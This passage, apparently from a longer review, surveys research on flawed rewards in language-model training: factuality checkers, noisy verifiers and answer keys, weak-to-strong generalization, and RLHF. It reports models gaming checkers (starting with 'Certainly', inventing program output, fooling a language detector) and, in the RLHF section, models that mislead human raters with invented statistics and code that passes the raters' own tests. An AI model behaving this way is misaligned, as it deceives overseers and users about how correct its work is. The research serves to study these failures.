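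A more lenient reward would give 0 to claims that the reference doesn't mention and subtract a point only for a contradiction, so the model wouldn't be penalized for undocumented truths. But if the reference documents 40% of the true claims of some kind and contradicts only 1% of the false ones, the model would gain reward on average from any guess with more than a 2.4% chance of being true.

### Training for factuality

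Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, scored the claims in pairs of answers for truthfulness and trained models to prefer the answer with the higher average score. One version checked the claims against a reference text. The other used the model's own confidence, which doesn't penalise a fact for being missing from the reference text but can't correct a mistake the model is confident about.

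Training on a fixed collection of answers can have the side effect of reducing the number of supported claims a model makes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each question and trained it on the one with the highest share of supported claims. The supported share rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell by a quarter.

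They then used reinforcement learning, with a faster version of VeriScore as the checker. The main part of the reward was *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. An extra claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported exceeds the answer's current score. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 9/11, so another claim needs a better than 82% chance of being supported. This threshold rises as the model improves, so a true but poorly documented claim is less and less likely to meet it.

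The researchers also tried adding a reward for the number of supported claims and another for answers that an AI judge preferred to the original model's. The last column shows how often a different judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 45% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
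| supported share | 70% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 44% |
| supported share and number | 75% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 37% |
| supported share and preference | 68% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54% |

The model trained with the second reward got the best factual scores but gave the worst answers, because it had learned to add correct general statements that had little to do with the question, like the remarks about climate and soil in the biography of Diego Suarez. Rewarding preferred answers mostly fixed this.

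In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a reward closer to the lenient one. An answer earns 1 if the retrieved web pages contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. An extra claim can never raise this reward, and an empty answer always earns 1, so a separate penalty for departing too far from the original model has to keep the answers informative. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

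With a suitable penalty, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but almost as many were correct (8.6 instead of 8.8). It also learned to say that it didn't know, declining to answer 55% of the time on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, and the published figures imply that its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

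Whether a model learns to abstain depends on the reward for abstaining. If "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, guessing can only help. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with such a reward and found that accuracy rose but the model stopped abstaining.

These results don't show what happened to true claims that the checker could not confirm. In the biographies, a claim counted as "correct" if the retrieved evidence supported it. The unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography, and some of the 16 that disappeared may have been true. Most were probably false, since the model got only about a fifth of the PopQA questions right. The same training could remove more true claims from a model that knew more. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people check their results, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive.

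### How much wrong reward training tolerates

Researchers have mostly studied mistaken rewards in mathematics and programming, where they can compare a faulty checker with a nearly perfect one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors. Their central quantity is

*J* = P(accepted | right) − P(accepted | wrong).

A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. In a mathematical model of training, any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, only more slowly. The trained model learns nothing if *J* is zero and unlearns what it knew if *J* is negative. In experiments on Python programming, training also went from helping to hurting as *J* fell below zero.

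Real training has to stop at some point, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a perfect checker led to a score of 20.8 in those experiments. With *J* at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one test, the checker rejected correct answers written in English. It rejected almost everything at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, with some delay.

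Misses did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it. Every answer then earned the full reward, so accuracy stopped improving at 64% instead of reaching 86%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write a program and make up the program's output, a habit associated with wrong answers.

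A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and training stalled. A checker that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the model to err in that direction.

The gaps in an encyclopedia resemble the rule against English, since both make the checker reject a recognisable kind of correct answer. A model can get around that rule by giving the right sum in Chinese. But if the encyclopedia doesn't cover minor chemists, the easiest way to avoid rejection is to say less about them. Egashira and colleagues note that a model learns nothing from a checker in a field where it rejects every answer.

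### Wrong answers in the training key

A checker can also make mistakes because its answer key is wrong, even if it compares answers with the key correctly. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier claims that errors in the key hardly matter. In one earlier study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost little accuracy when trained on a key that was supposed to contain only wrong answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed the right answers, training on the rest gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on a correct key. When a tenth of the key was wrong, scores were 1.5 points lower.

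Even training with an entirely wrong answer key improved the model's score when it had one attempt per question. Under the theory of random errors, the model should have got worse, because right answers never earned a reward. It had probably learned mainly to format its answers correctly, since it did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box.

The researchers also tested the effect of training on human mistakes. In a random sample of 600 entries from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, they corrected 372. Five models trained on the original entries were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

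Other researchers found that models tolerated wrong rewards much better. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. The inverted questions were chosen at random, whereas the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's key came from the model itself, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Similarly, if a model has learned Varga's birth year from the faulty encyclopedia and the checker uses that encyclopedia too, the model earns a reward each time it writes 1963.

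Some of the apparent tolerance for a checker's mistakes may come from the tests. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the results may not apply as widely as the number of studies suggests.

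### A student that surpasses its teacher

Wrong labels don't always hold a model back. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model to teach a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance.

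Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the best added method |
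|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student |
| chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% with teachers close to the student | clear gains, especially for large students |
| predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, rarely over 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

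On the language questions, the added method encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when they contradicted the teacher's labels. In chess, it helped to use a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. For the ChatGPT answers, the researchers first trained the student to continue the conversations, without using data on which answers people had preferred.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has most of the relevant knowledge from its original training, and that the labels mainly show it which task to perform. The teacher's mistakes are also hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. With longer training, the students began to copy the mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that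 moment required the correct labels.

The paper gives two reasons why its results may be too optimistic. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it could imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's. The model would then report what its supervisors would conclude, which is the outcome feared in the diamond example. Second, the students had already read plenty of human writing on similar tasks, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to bring out.

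Later work has examined which of the teacher's mistakes the student keeps. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge: a teacher that scores 70% can bring a student from 60% to 75% if each has knowledge the other lacks. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which the errors a student keeps depend on how the two models' internal representations overlap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher needs to be accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that training shouldn't go on too long.

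Removing doubtful labels helps, but it tends to remove the hard questions too. Shi, Cheng and colleagues therefore improved the questions as well as the labels in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). On mathematics problems, some of their student models recovered the whole performance gap.

### Answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed nearly the opposite. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program learns to predict people's ratings and its predictions serve as the reward. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and had people judge answers from before and after training. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two options and could see the passage,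 which was about 5,000 tokens long. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

Training made people approve of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while the share of correct answers barely rose. Wrong answers became much more convincing:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
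| reading questions, general ratings of chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| programs, the two easiest tests for each problem | 30% | 48% |

With the first of these rewards, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selected quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of. In one example, the program written before training passed 58% of the full set of tests and the one written after training passed 27%, but only the later program passed the student's own tests.

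Nobody had asked the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. The likely cause of the misleading answers was therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The percentages are a poor guide to current products because the models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

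### Why the outcomes differ

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the teacher labelled every example before the student's training began, so nothing the student wrote could change a label. Wen and colleagues instead trained models by rewarding their own answers. Whenever the checker missed a mistake in an answer, training made similar answers more likely. Burns and colleagues left open whether a student that surpasses its teacher could serve as a checker in reinforcement learning without another model learning to exploit it.

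A student is therefore likely to surpass its teacher when it already knows the subject, the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern the student can easily learn, and training stops early. Persuasive errors are likely when the model can influence the verdict through its writing and the checker relies on signs of quality that are easier to produce than a correct answer. The model also has to encounter the weakness during training. In the arithmetic experiments, rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared before they could do any harm.

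By this reasoning, a typo in one encyclopedia article is a minor danger in training. A model may learn the wrong birth year for Varga, but it can't learn much else from the error. If the encyclopedia leaves out most minor chemists, however, the model learns the same lesson from each of them and can apply it to chemists who never came up in training.

Occasionally using a better checker can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for one training step in ten, models that had stalled started to improve again. They needed it for every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the models mostly kept the habit that the faulty checker had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.
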